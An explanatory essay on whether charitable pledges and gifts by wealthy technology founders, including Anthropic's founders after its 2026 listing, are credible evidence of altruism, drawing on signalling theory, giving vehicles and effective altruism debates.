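# Charitable giving by wealthy technology founders as evidence of altruistic commitment

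## Why the giving of technology founders is in question

Technology founders are among the world's largest charitable donors, but they have promised far more than they have given so far. Since 2010, more than 250 very rich individuals and couples, many of them from technology, have publicly pledged to give away most of their wealth. In January 2026, the seven founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, separately promised to give away 80% of theirs. Admirers and sceptics disagree about whether such promises are a sign of character or a form of advertising. The disagreement matters more than it once did because some of these founders ask the public to trust them with a technology they themselves call dangerous.

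Leaders of AI companies make large claims about their purposes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, says the company aims to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI describes its mission in similar terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made similar claims about personal wealth. In an essay that Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, he wrote of inequality that wealthy people "have an obligation to help solve this problem". In another passage, which the blog *soup of numbers and operations* reproduces, he wrote that those who lead the AI boom should give away "both their wealth and their power".

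The founders who say they are pursuing a noble mission are also becoming extremely rich. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's founders was worth about $20 billion on paper after its shares began trading in November 2026. Outsiders can see the founders' statements and fortunes but not their motives. A founder who cared only about money would have good reasons to make the same statements, since a noble mission helps attract staff and customers and may make regulators more lenient.

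Few US adults trust the leaders of technology companies to act in the public's interest, according to *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026), a Pew Research Center report. In August 2026, a CNBC poll asked about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI and 70% distrusted Elon Musk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted of the nine, at only 35%. Polls like these measure reputation, and an executive may be more or less trustworthy than the public believes.

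Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's purpose will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly" (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). Charitable giving attracts attention because it is one of the few places where a founder's concern for others has a cost that outsiders can try to measure. Kreps also said that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". If she is right, many founders are sincere, but some may still be mistaken about what is good for humanity, and a large gift can at most be evidence of their sincerity.

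### Effective altruism and the two pledges

Much of the argument about founders' giving comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good and encourages large donations. It developed around 2010 among philosophers and students, many of them readers of the moral philosopher Peter Singer. Its members give mainly to global health, animal welfare and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from AI. Olson (2026) noted in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to the movement. The Trump White House has sharply attacked effective altruism.

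One of the movement's early ideas was earning to give, which means choosing a highly paid career, such as one in finance, in order to donate much of the income. This makes a high salary compatible with altruism, but it is hard for outsiders to distinguish a trader who plans to give the money away later from one who does not.

The movement's best-known promise is the 10% Pledge. Giving What We Can, which runs it, describes it in *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation* as a lifetime commitment to give at least a tenth of one's income to highly effective charities. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, classes it as public, non-binding and legally unenforceable. The pledge passed 10,000 signers in August 2025. Signers and other donors, roughly 20,000 people in all, record a little over $80 million of gifts a year. Each Anthropic founder sold about $280 million of shares at the listing,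 about three and a half times that amount. The pledge also suits founders badly because it is based on income. Someone with a modest salary and billions in unsold shares could keep it by giving away a tiny fraction of their wealth.

Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates founded the Giving Pledge in 2010 for people with at least a billion dollars, or who would have that much had they not given it away. According to the Giving Pledge's *Frequently asked questions*, signers promise the majority of their wealth to charitable causes, during their lifetimes or in their wills. Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison and Elon Musk have all signed. The organisers set no timetable and state that the pledge is "not an oversight organization". The pledge excludes gifts to political parties and candidates but allows gifts to a signer's own foundation. A signer can therefore keep the promise by moving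 most of their fortune into a foundation that their family runs.

### What a founder owns

Founders seldom hold billions in cash. They own shares in the company they started, and those shares have no open market until the company lists on a stock exchange. Private companies often restrict sales as well. In May 2026, Anthropic warned that any transfer of its stock without board approval "is void", as Axios reported in *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026).

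Insiders usually cannot sell their shares as soon as a company lists. Before the listing, they normally sign a lockup agreement with the underwriter, the bank that sells the new shares, to prevent a flood of insider selling after the first day of trading. Most lockups last 180 days, and US law requires the company to disclose the terms in its prospectus, according to *Initial Public Offerings*, a bulletin for investors. Some last longer. Anthropic's founders face a lockup of up to 365 days, though they may be able to sell part of their holding about halfway through, as Canelakes (2026) explained in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

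A founder who has given little by a certain date may have had little to give, but how far that excuses them depends on the case. A board can approve a transfer to a charity just as it can approve a sale, and founders usually have strong influence on the board. Many also sell some shares at the listing. Each Anthropic founder raised $280 million in cash, though this was only between 1% and 2% of their holding.

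The value of a holding also changes. Anthropic's first public trade was at $111.50 a share on November 19, and by the close on November 23 the price had fallen to $87.64. Each founder has roughly 240 million shares, so each lost about $5.7 billion on paper in three trading days. A promise to give a percentage of one's shares still holds after such a fall, but the dollar figure in the headline is no longer accurate.

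Shares usually carry votes, so a founder who gives them away loses some say over the company, but companies can separate votes from economic ownership. At Anthropic, a single special share with no economic rights gives a company of the founders 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. Founders keep control rights of this kind, meaning votes and board powers, when they give their other shares to charity. A gift of shares may therefore hand over only wealth, which is one of the two things Amodei said AI's leaders should give away.

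### Five ways to give it away

The simplest gift goes straight to a charity that runs its own programmes, such as a food bank. Once the charity accepts the money or shares, the donor cannot take them back, and the charity decides how to use them within any conditions it agreed to. Few details of the gift have to be public. US charities report their total income but need not name their donors. Directors and senior officers of a listed company must report gifts of its shares to the securities regulator within two business days, but need not name the recipient. Donors who give shares that have risen in value generally avoid the capital gains tax they would owe on a sale and can deduct the gift from their taxable income, so the gift costs them less than its face value.

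A private foundation is a charity, usually funded and directed by one donor or family, that passes money on to others as grants. The donor can't take a gift back for private use, but can chair the board and choose every grant. US law requires the foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, so one whose investments earn more than that can comply indefinitely without shrinking. In return for the donor's control, the foundation must disclose more than any other giving vehicle. It files a public return each year that lists its assets, its grants and the recipients.

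A donor who uses a donor-advised fund gives up legal control of the money but keeps most of the practical influence over it. The fund is an account at a public charity. *Legal Background on the Charitable Purpose of Donor-Advised Funds*, from the Council on Foundations, quotes the statute, which requires the charity to own and control the account. The donor only recommends grants, and the charity must be free to refuse, though it seldom does. The donor gets the tax benefit at the start. In an example from testimony by the IRS, the US tax authority, a donor puts in $1 million, deducts the whole amount that year, and advises on grants in later years. No law sets a date by which the money must leave the account. Outsiders cannot follow the money either, because the charity publishes figures for its accounts as a group and does not link grants to particular donors.

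Some founders prefer a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary form of private business. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, chose one in 2015 for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. An LLC can make grants, but it can also invest in companies, pay for lobbying or give cash to individuals. Olson reports that Anthropic cited flexibility as its reason for using an LLC for its corporate giving fund. This flexibility makes commitment harder for outsiders to judge, because moving shares into an LLC doesn't commit the owner to giving anything. The owner still owns the shares and can take them back. There is no minimum payout and no public list of grants, and the tax deduction comes only when the LLC gives something to a charity.

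A bequest is the least binding form of giving during the donor's lifetime because a will can be changed at any time, and after the donor dies, other people decide what happens to the money. Buffett, who died in December 2026, had given away at least $66 billion of stock and left his three children to distribute the rest to charity, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Warren Buffett, Legendary Investor and Philanthropist, Dies at 96* (2026). The outcome is less clear for Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, whom the Giving Pledge presents as an example of someone who gives through his estate. Nonprofit Quarterly, a magazine for the charitable sector, reported that years after his death in 2018, much of that estate was still in a trust controlled by his sister. A will that goes through probate becomes a public record, but large estates often pass through trusts, which stay private.

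### From promise to working charity

A large gift tends to pass through three stages, whatever vehicle the donor uses. The donor first promises the gift, nearly always in a pledge that can lawfully be withdrawn. The donor then transfers money or shares to the vehicle, and cannot take them back if it is a foundation or a donor-advised fund. Finally, the vehicle makes a grant to a working charity. Years can separate one stage from the next, and a news report may use the word "gave" for any of them.

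A small corporate example shows how far a pledge can exceed what working charities have received. In November 2026 Anthropic pledged $50 million, through 2027, to a donor-advised fund for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Canelakes found that $500,000, or 1% of the pledge, had so far gone to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other recipients.

The same gap appears among signers of the Giving Pledge. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, counted $206 billion in gifts by signers over the pledge's first 15 years. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, about $164 billion went to foundations and $5 billion to donor-advised funds, which leaves $37 billion, or 18%, given directly to working charities. That 18% is a minimum for the share that has reached working charities, because foundations have since passed on part of what they received, and the count does not show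 how much.

The historian of philanthropy Benjamin Soskis judged that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", in the Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (ABC News, 2026). But delay is weak evidence of reluctance. "The challenge is that deploying philanthropic capital is hard," Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, said in the same story. A careful donor with $10 billion may need years to find good uses for it, and during those years a donor who delays to keep enjoying the reputation and the control will look the same.

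Whether a founder's giving is evidence of commitment depends on three questions. The first is whether giving can be informative even in principle, since a selfish person with a large enough fortune could afford the same gift. The second is how much the very rich give, how soon, through which vehicles, and how often they keep their promises. The third and hardest is whether giving predicts any other behavior. People who worry about AI want to know how a founder will act when safety and profit conflict, and a generous donor could still run a company recklessly.

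## When a gift can reveal the giver's motives: the theory of signals

A gift can be evidence of altruism even if a selfish person could easily afford it, as long as selfish people make such gifts less often than altruists do. Such a gift is a credible signal, an action that is evidence of a hidden trait because people without the trait are less likely to take it. Economists have mostly studied costly signals, which are credible because the action is more burdensome for people who lack the trait.

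Amanda Askell, a philosopher who later joined Anthropic, uses "signal" more broadly in *Some noise on signaling* (2017), to mean any action, statement or property of a person that gives someone else evidence about that person. Such a signal may require no sacrifice, and even one that takes a lot of time or money may leave the sender no worse off overall. Askell gives the example of a trainee pilot, who needs hundreds of hours of supervised flying to prove competence. A trainee who loves flying may be glad to put in the hours.

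The same is true of donors. An altruist may be happier after giving away a fortune, so a gift can be evidence of altruism even if the donor didn't suffer. It is evidence if a selfish founder in the same position would have refused to make it.

### Spence's model

The standard theory comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In its model, employers can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant will be. There are two groups of applicants, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. Education doesn't make either group more productive, but y units of it cost the less productive group y and the more productive group only y/2, counting time and effort as well as fees.

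Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least t units of education is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and pay wages to match. Only reaching t raises an applicant's wage, so everyone chooses either zero or exactly t. After the cost of education, a less productive applicant would get 2 − t with it and 1 without it, and so goes without if t is more than 1. A more productive applicant would get 2 − t/2 with it, and so chooses it if t is less than 2. For any t between 1 and 2, therefore, only the more productive group gets the education, which confirms the employers' belief, so the arrangement lasts. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. At t = 1.5, for example, education would leave a more productive applicant with 1.25 and a less productive one with only 0.5, while either would get 1 without it.

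The same market can also settle into a pooling equilibrium, in which everyone gets the same education and employers learn nothing from it about who is more productive. If the two groups are equal in size, the average applicant is worth 1.5. Employers pay 1.5 to anyone with t units of education and 1 to anyone with less, whom they assume to be less productive. If t is below 0.5, even the less productive applicants would rather get the education than accept a wage of 1, so everyone gets it.

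Education separates the two groups only if it costs less for people with the trait employers care about. If it cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice. Applicants must also be able to choose a suitable level of education. Spence points out that if they could buy only one unit or three, one unit would cost too little to deter the less productive group, and three would cost the more productive group more than it was worth.

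### Two types of founder

In the case of charitable giving, a founder who is either altruistic or selfish takes the place of the applicant, and the public takes the place of the employer. The reward for being thought altruistic is the business advantages of a good name and the pleasure of being admired. A gift of $1 billion takes the same sum from either type of founder, and tax relief can reduce the bill for both. But the altruist also values the good that the money does, so the gift has a lower net cost for the altruist, as Spence's argument requires.

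If the reward for appearing altruistic is larger than the altruist's net cost but smaller than the selfish founder's, only the altruist gives. If it is larger than both, both give and the gift no longer distinguishes them. The reward shrinks when everyone gives, because observers then credit each donor with only average altruism, so a selfish founder gives only if this smaller reward still exceeds their net cost. Some altruists have a net cost below zero and would give even without an audience.

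Cartwright and Patel (2011), in *How Category Reporting Can Improve Fundraising*, calculated how large a gift must be to distinguish a generous donor from a miser. Each donor in their model has a preferred gift, which is larger for the generous donor, and in their main example a donor's loss grows with the square of the distance from that gift. If the miser prefers to give a, and esteem is worth E, the miser will give at most a + √E to look generous. Suppose the miser prefers to give $1 billion and the generous founder $3 billion. If E is 1, the miser will give at most $2 billion, so the generous founder's preferred gift is enough to stand out. If E is 9, the miser will give up to $4 billion, so the generous founder has to give $4 billion to stand out.

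So the more a giver gains from being trusted, the larger a gift must be to count as evidence. The heads of AI companies may gain far more from public trust than, say, the owner of a chain of shops, so a gift that would be good evidence about the shop owner might be quite weak evidence about them.

Public pledges report giving in broad categories, which makes it harder to tell generous founders from misers. An observer who learns that a founder has signed the Giving Pledge knows little more than that the founder has promised to give away at least half of their wealth. Cartwright and Patel show that a low published threshold can increase total donations because misers raise their gifts to reach it, but observers who see only the category then can't distinguish those misers from more generous donors. Charities may accept this because they receive more money, but an outsider who wants to know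 a founder's character should prefer a high threshold or exact figures.

Spence's model leaves out reputation, which may make a pledge more credible. He assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, so only the cost of a signal can make it credible. Founders, however, are in public life for decades, and one who openly broke a promise might lose the trust of staff, investors and officials. That risk could make even a revocable pledge somewhat credible. The risk is small when the promise has no timetable, though, because a signer of the Giving Pledge can go on intending to give until death without clearly breaking the pledge.

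### How far a pledge should move an observer

Altruistic founders and other founders sometimes act alike, so an observer can only estimate the probability that a founder is altruistic. Using Bayes' rule, the observer starts with an initial estimate, then compares how likely an altruist would be to take the action in question with how likely anyone else would be. The larger the ratio of the first likelihood to the second, the more the action should raise the estimate.

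Suppose an observer thinks 30% of founders are altruistic, and that 80% of altruists but only 40% of the others would sign a pledge. Out of 100 founders, 24 altruists and 28 others would sign, so the probability that a founder who signs is altruistic is 24/52, or 46%. Now suppose 60% of altruists but only 10% of the others would make a large irrevocable transfer. Then 18 altruists and 7 others would make the transfer, so the probability that a founder who makes it is altruistic is 18/25, or 72%.

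Nobody has measured these inputs. They are illustrative values that show how the inference works, including for founders who do less than they might. The table's last row assumes that everyone who makes the transfer has also signed the pledge.

| What the founder does | Altruists who do this | Others who do this | Estimate that the founder is altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a pledge | 80% | 40% | 46% |
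| Does not sign | 20% | 60% | 13% |
| Makes an irrevocable transfer | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| Signs, but makes no transfer | 20% | 30% | 22% |

If a founder signs the pledge but never transfers anything, the observer's estimate falls to 22%, below the initial 30%, because the failure to transfer lowers the estimate by more than the pledge raised it. This applies only to founders who have had a fair chance to make the transfer, which excludes those whose shares are still in a lockup.

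The observer also should not count the pledge and the transfer as independent evidence. If everyone who transfers money has already pledged, the 72% estimate includes whatever the pledge revealed.

The estimate depends most on how often selfish founders act like altruists. If fashion or good public relations advice led 70% of them to sign, instead of 40%, a signature would raise the estimate only from 30% to 33%. *Charity, signaling, and welfare* (Brokensha, Eriksson and Ravenscroft, 2016) makes a related point about charities, which raise more by letting donors display their kindness. If charities stress the display too much, however, giving no longer signals kindness effectively, and people have less reason to give.

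### What giving away 80% costs

The selfish founder's willingness to give depends on how much worse off the gift would leave them, which its dollar amount measures poorly. Economists measure this with a utility function, which describes how much a person values each level of wealth. In nearly all such functions, an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, but how quickly its value falls as wealth grows varies between functions.

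Someone with wealth W who gives away 80% keeps 0.2W. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the giver's loss of utility is log W − log 0.2W = log 5, or about 1.61, regardless of W. On this assumption, a promise to give 80% is an equal sacrifice for billionaires and people with modest savings alike.

If utility is −1/W instead, where W is wealth, the value of an extra dollar falls faster as wealth grows. Giving away 80% lowers utility from −1/W to −5/W, a loss of 4/W. A founder who goes from $14 billion to $2.8 billion therefore loses 1/1,400 as much utility as a person who goes from $10 million to $2 million. This seems closer to common sense if wealth matters only for what it can buy, because it is hard to name anything a family could buy for itself with $14 billion but not with $2.8 billion.

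Even so, an irrevocable gift of 80% would be strong evidence against simple greed. Someone who cared only about the size of their own fortune would give that much only if doing so made the remaining 20% grow at least fivefold. This holds for either utility function, and for any other in which more wealth is better. Good publicity may help a company, but it is very unlikely to multiply its value by five.

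The second utility function changes how small a non-financial reward can be and still make giving worthwhile. With wealth measured in millions of dollars, giving lowers utility by 0.4 for the person with $10 million and by about 0.0003 for the founder. If public admiration were worth 0.001 to each of them, the founder would gain by giving and the other person wouldn't. Very rich people can therefore gain admiration for a loss of utility so small that it would deter almost nobody in their position. So a billionaire's gift is much better evidence that the donor is not simply greedy than that the donor is an altruist.

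When giving requires little sacrifice, a founder's choice not to give also reveals more about their motives. If parting with 80% of $14 billion is nearly painless, a founder who keeps it all is passing up an enormous amount of good for almost no personal benefit. Either that founder isn't very altruistic, plans to give later, or values the money for something other than spending it.

Even a very rich donor may lose status by giving. According to the blog post *Charity as conspicuous consumption*, the media owner Ted Turner complained that the Forbes 400, a ranking of the richest Americans, discourages giving because a large gift moves the donor down the list. For donors who care about the list, this loss of status doesn't shrink as their wealth grows, which would make the gift better evidence of altruism than the arithmetic above implies. But the gift may also raise their status elsewhere,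 and for many donors the gain is probably larger than the loss.

### Wealth, prestige and image

Some economists think that many gifts are displays of wealth, as Amihai Glazer and Kai Konrad proposed in 1996. In a simple version of their mechanism, a donor with income w gives an amount d, and observers grant the donor status s(d). The donor keeps increasing the gift until u′(w − d) = s′(d), when another dollar of spending on themselves is worth as much as the status from another dollar of giving. A rich person values extra spending less, and so reaches this point at a larger gift. Because poorer people find the gift too painful to copy, observers can work out the donor's income from it.

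Glazer and Konrad's *A Signaling Explanation for Charity*, as summarized on AcaWiki, gives two reasons why a donation may display wealth better than a yacht does. Social norms discourage showy spending, and luxury goods can be fake. Glazer and Konrad also noted that few donors give anonymously. In one year, 29 of the 2,240 donations to the Pittsburgh Philharmonic were anonymous.

This explanation doesn't fit founders of listed companies well. Securities filings show how many shares they own, and newspapers multiply that number by the share price, so these founders don't need to make a gift to prove they are rich. Glazer and Konrad expected the motive to vanish if everyone knew that incomes were equal. The explanation may fit founders better if their companies are still private.

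When a founder's wealth is public, observers can also compare the gift with the fortune. When they don't know the fortune, a larger gift can make the donor look less generous. For example, people might guess that someone who gives $1,000 earns $20,000, and that someone who gives $2,000 earns $100,000. The first donor would then seem to have given 5% of their income and the second only 2%. Bracha and Vesterlund (2017), in *Mixed signals*, tested whether this affects how much people give. They seated participants in groups of six and set them maths problems. The best three in each group earned $35, the other three earned $15, and all could then give some of it to charity. Most earlier experiments had found that people give more when others can see their donations. In this one they didn't, largely because low earners whose incomes were hidden gave less when their donations were visible. They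 reduced their gifts to a level that few high earners would choose, apparently because they preferred looking poor and generous to looking rich and stingy.

Bracha and Vesterlund treat generosity as the share of income given, and cite the widow in Luke's Gospel whose two small coins counted for more than the gifts of the rich. But the widow gave "all she had to live on", which a percentage doesn't fully capture. A founder who gives away 80% or even 99% of $14 billion still has plenty to live on.

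A donor may also want prestige for the gift itself, whether or not it proves wealth. Harbaugh (1998), in *What do donations buy?*, quotes George Bernard Shaw, who wrote in 1896 that the millionaire "does not really care whether his money does good or not" so long as giving it away eases his conscience and raises his social status. Harbaugh models these two motives with a utility function U(x, p, d), where x is private spending, p is prestige, and d is "warm glow", an inner satisfaction that grows with the size of the donation. If nobody reports the gift, the donor gives until another dollar would add as much utility through private spending as through warm glow, or Ux = Ud, where the letter after U marks the source of the extra utility. If the charity publishes the amount, each dollar given also brings prestige, so the condition becomes Ux = Ud + Up and the donor gives more.

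Harbaugh studied a law school that stopped publishing every alumni gift and began listing donors by category. He compared the 15 most common donation amounts before and after the change. Every amount that had become the minimum for a category grew more popular, and all but one of the others became less popular. Warm glow can't explain this, because a donor's inner satisfaction shouldn't depend on where the school sets its category minimums, so at least some of the alumni cared about the list.

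The law school's donors still gave money, and Harbaugh's evidence can't show how much they would have given without the list. Askell considers a donor who gives 10% of their income but would give 8% if they gained nothing from others knowing about it. Treating the full 10% as a measure of altruism would slightly overstate this donor's altruism, and would overstate it much more for a donor who would otherwise give nothing. The best measure of a founder's altruism is the amount they would give if publicity brought them no benefit, which outsiders almost never see.

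Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, put all these motives into one equation. A donor chooses a gift a so that C′(a) = v + my + r, where C′(a) is the cost of giving a little more and v is the donor's intrinsic wish to give. The term my is the material reward per dollar given, y, multiplied by how much the donor cares about money, m, and r is the gain in reputation. Observers see the gift, which depends on the sum of the three motives, and have to guess how much of that sum is v.

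How well observers can infer altruism from a gift depends on how much each motive varies from person to person. In the simplest case, where the motives are independent, the share of an unusually large gift that observers should credit to altruism is Var(v) / (Var(v) + y²Var(m) + Var(r)). Here Var is variance, a measure of spread, v is altruism, m is the desire for material reward, r is the desire for reputation, and y is the size of the material reward. If there is no material reward, and donors differ as much in their desire for reputation as in their altruism, the share is one half. A material reward lowers the share further, because the gift may also reflect a desire for that reward.

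Publicity makes it even harder to infer motives from a gift because it gives more weight to differences in how much people care about their image. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, when publicity is intense, increasing it eightfold only doubles the reputational incentive to give and cuts the share that observers should credit to altruism to about a quarter of what it was. A widely publicized pledge is therefore a worse guide to motive than a gift of the same size that few people hear about.

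Donors seem to understand this. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood donation programme. Among the women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% when offered about $7, and 53% when they could pass the payment on to charity. This is consistent with the women wanting their donation to look kind, to others or to themselves. The effect was much weaker among the men.

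The motives a gift reveals also depend on how many other people give. When few do, giving brings honour and abstaining brings little shame. As giving becomes normal, the honour fades because donors now include less altruistic people, and those who still refuse look worse. If pledging ever became routine among AI founders, refusals would stand out and a signature would be almost no evidence of altruism.

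Secret gifts avoid much of the suspicion about motives. Bénabou and Tirole say that people widely regard anonymous donations as the most admirable kind, and that they typically make up less than 1% of the total. Yet a perfectly secret gift can't be a signal, since nobody knows about it. Discover's *Larry David and the Game Theory of Anonymous Donations* describes Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak's answer that donations are never fully anonymous, and that the few people who find out learn that the donor was generous and probably wasn't seeking fame. A donor can exploit this, like the character in David's television comedy whose "anonymous" gift is known to everyone at a party. Gifts that a founder made quietly, years before becoming famous, are harder to attribute to selfish motives.

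### Giving up money and giving up control

Wealth gives a founder spending money, status and control over what happens in the world. A gift can reduce any or none of these. Losing spending money is trivial for a billionaire, and giving may well raise their status. Whether they lose control depends on what they give and to whom. A founder who moves non-voting shares into a foundation they chair still runs the company and now also directs a large charity.

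In a footnote, Spence observed that the cost of a signal may be related to one ability and unrelated to another, so a qualification can be informative for some jobs and useless for others. The same applies to traits of character. Giving money away is a large sacrifice for someone who loves money, but a small one for someone who mainly wants power, provided that they keep their votes and board seats. If the gift wins them influence, they may gain more than they lose. Such a person will give about as readily as an altruist.

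A variation on the earlier calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 30% of founders are altruists, 40% mainly want money and 30% mainly want power. Suppose also that 60% of the altruists, 10% of those who want money and 50% of those who want power make an irrevocable gift of money. Once a founder has made the gift, the chance that they mainly want money falls from 40% to 11%. The chance that they are an altruist rises from 30% to 49%, but the chance that they mainly want power also rises, from 30% to 41%. The gift makes greed a much less likely motive but barely helps to distinguish altruists from power-seekers.

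For an AI company, the most important distinction is probably between love of money and love of power. A founder who loves money might cut corners on safety to raise the share price. One who loves power might do so to stay ahead of rivals, or might resist any outside check on the company, even while living simply and giving billions to good causes.

To learn how much founders want power, an observer would need to see them give up things that power-seekers want to keep. They could surrender votes, let an independent board dismiss them, give money to charities they don't direct, or support laws that would bind their own company. Anthropic's founders have kept a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters, so their promised gifts of shares aren't this kind of evidence.

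Keeping control is not good evidence of bad motives either. An altruist who believes that AI is dangerous, and that other people would handle it worse, has a strong reason to keep control of the company. Giving it up might then be as hard for the altruist as for a power-seeker, in which case Spence's condition fails. Both would keep their votes and offer the same explanation. To tell them apart, an outsider would have to look at how they used their control, especially when someone else had a good claim to overrule them.

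## The case for judging commitment by donations, and the case against

By early 2022 effective altruists had more money to spend than ever, and some worried about how it looked. Rosenfeld (2022) warned in an EA Forum post, *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, that people often saw the movement's spending as wasteful and self-serving. The money also gave people a selfish reason to call themselves effective altruists.

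A reader of the post defended judging commitment by donations, arguing that when a community claims to be altruistic, outsiders may reasonably look for acts that a desire for money or praise wouldn't explain equally well. The reader thought that in practice this means visible personal sacrifice, so the 10% Pledge adds to the movement's credibility, while lavish spending probably doesn't.

Evidence of altruism doesn't have to rule out every selfish motive, since critics can always invent one. Outsiders need this evidence less when they can trust a founder's word. Askell notes in *Some noise on signaling* that people known for being honest about themselves, even when lying would benefit them, have less need of other signals. Judging by the polls, few technology founders have that reputation.

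The reader also wanted the movement to change whom it admires. It tends to celebrate brilliant researchers, some of whom live in relative luxury even if they have taken the pledge. The reader suggested that the next keynote speaker might be someone who had once gone on an effective hunger strike. Yet several of the movement's leaders give away a great deal. One for the World and Giving What We Can, which both promote giving, wrote in a 2022 forum post that the philosopher Toby Ord had donated 26% of his lifetime earnings. Another philosopher, Will MacAskill, gave away everything he earned above a modest threshold.

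Donating a quarter of an academic salary makes the donor's life less comfortable, but almost no founder could pass a test that required giving up comfort. The reader's original wording, which requires only acts that selfishness explains less well, suits founders better.

### Habits and norms

Effective altruists also recommend giving for its effect on the giver. In their 2022 post, One for the World and Giving What We Can argued that donating can help people resist "value drift", the gradual loss of their original ideals, and that people who wait for a better opportunity often end up giving less. If so, a founder who has given steadily for years is more likely to stay committed than one who plans to start at sixty, even if both are equally sincere today.

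The post's figures only weakly support this. Among One for the World's donors, the median monthly donor gives 25 times as much per year as the median annual donor. But people who sign up to give every month were probably already keener, so the comparison can't show that the habit made them generous. The post also excludes the very rich, who tend to give huge sums at irregular intervals. Commenters also doubted the psychology. One thought a costly commitment could just as easily annoy people and weaken their attachment to the cause, and another said that giving had made them drift away from the movement years before.

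Founders' values may still drift, since their lives change more than most people's. An irrevocable transfer protects against this whether or not giving becomes a habit.

Another argument for giving is that public donations encourage other people to donate. In Giving What We Can's *The virtues of virtue signalling* (2024), a political theorist describes giving away 10% of their income for two years without telling anyone, for fear of looking like a braggart, and how they came to think this secrecy was a moral mistake. Most people do what they think their peers do, even when they believe something else is right. In very corrupt societies, for example, people usually condemn corruption but take part in it anyway. Donations can change people's idea of what is normal only if they are public, and each new public donor makes giving a little easier for the next.

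An altruist therefore has a good reason to publicise a gift, but a vain donor can give the same reason, so observers shouldn't treat publicity as proof of vanity or as evidence of altruism. An altruist should also be happy for pledges to become routine if more money reaches charities, even though each pledge would then be weaker evidence of commitment.

Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing donor who sits on the board of Giving What We Can's US arm, agrees that donors should be open and lists his own gifts online. But in *Signaling with Small Orange Diamonds* (Kaufman, 2024), he explained why he had not adopted the orange diamond that the organisation wanted pledgers to put in their usernames. He thought that symbols made people look "very online" and that the diamond would bring his advocacy into unrelated conversations. Giving was also only one of the causes he might advertise, along with housing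 and immigration. He decided to use the diamond only on the EA Forum.

None of these reasons concerns how much he gives. According to the 2022 forum post, he and his wife, Julia Wise, donate 30% to 50% of their income. Observers who relied on the diamond would have missed Kaufman on most websites, and on the EA Forum they couldn't have distinguished him from someone who gives 10%.

### Sacrifice, imitation and judgement

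Kaufman also rejects sacrifice as a measure of altruism. In *Altruism isn't about sacrifice* (2013), he wrote that he tries to do as much good as possible with as little sacrifice as possible. Someone who delivers meals to homeless people by hand in 100-degree heat gives up a lot, but Kaufman thinks "what matters is how much they're helping". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that an altruistic act need not involve self-sacrifice and may have partly selfish motives.

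How much a donor sacrifices can differ enormously from how much good the donation does. Giving What We Can cites an estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation can save a life for $3,000 to $8,000. At those prices, a teacher who gave half of a $60,000 salary would save about four to ten lives. A founder who gave $1 billion out of $20 billion would hardly notice the loss and would save at least 125,000 lives, if the charity could spend that much equally well.

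Defenders of costly signals can reply that they use sacrifice to learn about the donor and measure the gift's value separately. The forum essay *Virtue signaling is sometimes the best or the only metric we have* makes this point about veganism. Being vegan takes forethought and regular social sacrifice, so it is evidence of commitment whether or not it is the best way to help animals. This is reasonable, but it means a founder who follows Kaufman's advice will look less committed than one who suffers more, even when the second founder helps less.

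Observers can partly correct for this by looking at where the money goes. If some charities do a hundred times as much good per dollar as others, as Giving What We Can says, a founder who gives $100 million to a mediocre charity might have done as much good by giving $1 million to one of the best. Researching charities costs little money by a billionaire's standards and earns little praise, so a donor who takes the trouble to choose well probably cares about the result.

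Any signal that brings rewards also attracts imitators. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, accuses the technology industry of using effective altruism to clean up its image. A commenter on *The biggest risk of free-spending EA is not optics or epistemics* argues that if half the movement's members were grifters, it would lose far more than half of its effectiveness, because grifters benefit from making it hard to tell who is doing real work.

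Those grifters would be taking the movement's money, though. Imitators who give money away do less harm, since someone who donates $1 billion for bed nets purely for the reputation still provides the nets. Imitation mainly undermines signals that are easy to fake, such as mission statements and revocable pledges. A large gift is also poor evidence of commitment if the money belonged to someone else. In 2022 one of the movement's two main sources of funding was Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of defrauding his customers.

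Even a perfect test of sincerity would not measure judgement. In an online discussion of Elon Musk's plan for a colony on Mars, one commenter said that nearly all heads of public-facing companies tell inspiring stories about improving the world, but that far from all put those aims first day to day. The commenter asked whether Musk had ever paid researchers to find out if reducing AI risk would help the colony more than space technology would, and guessed that he hadn't. The commenter had no particular reason to think Musk insincere, but worried that leaders can make mistakes that ruin their long-term aim without looking any less successful.

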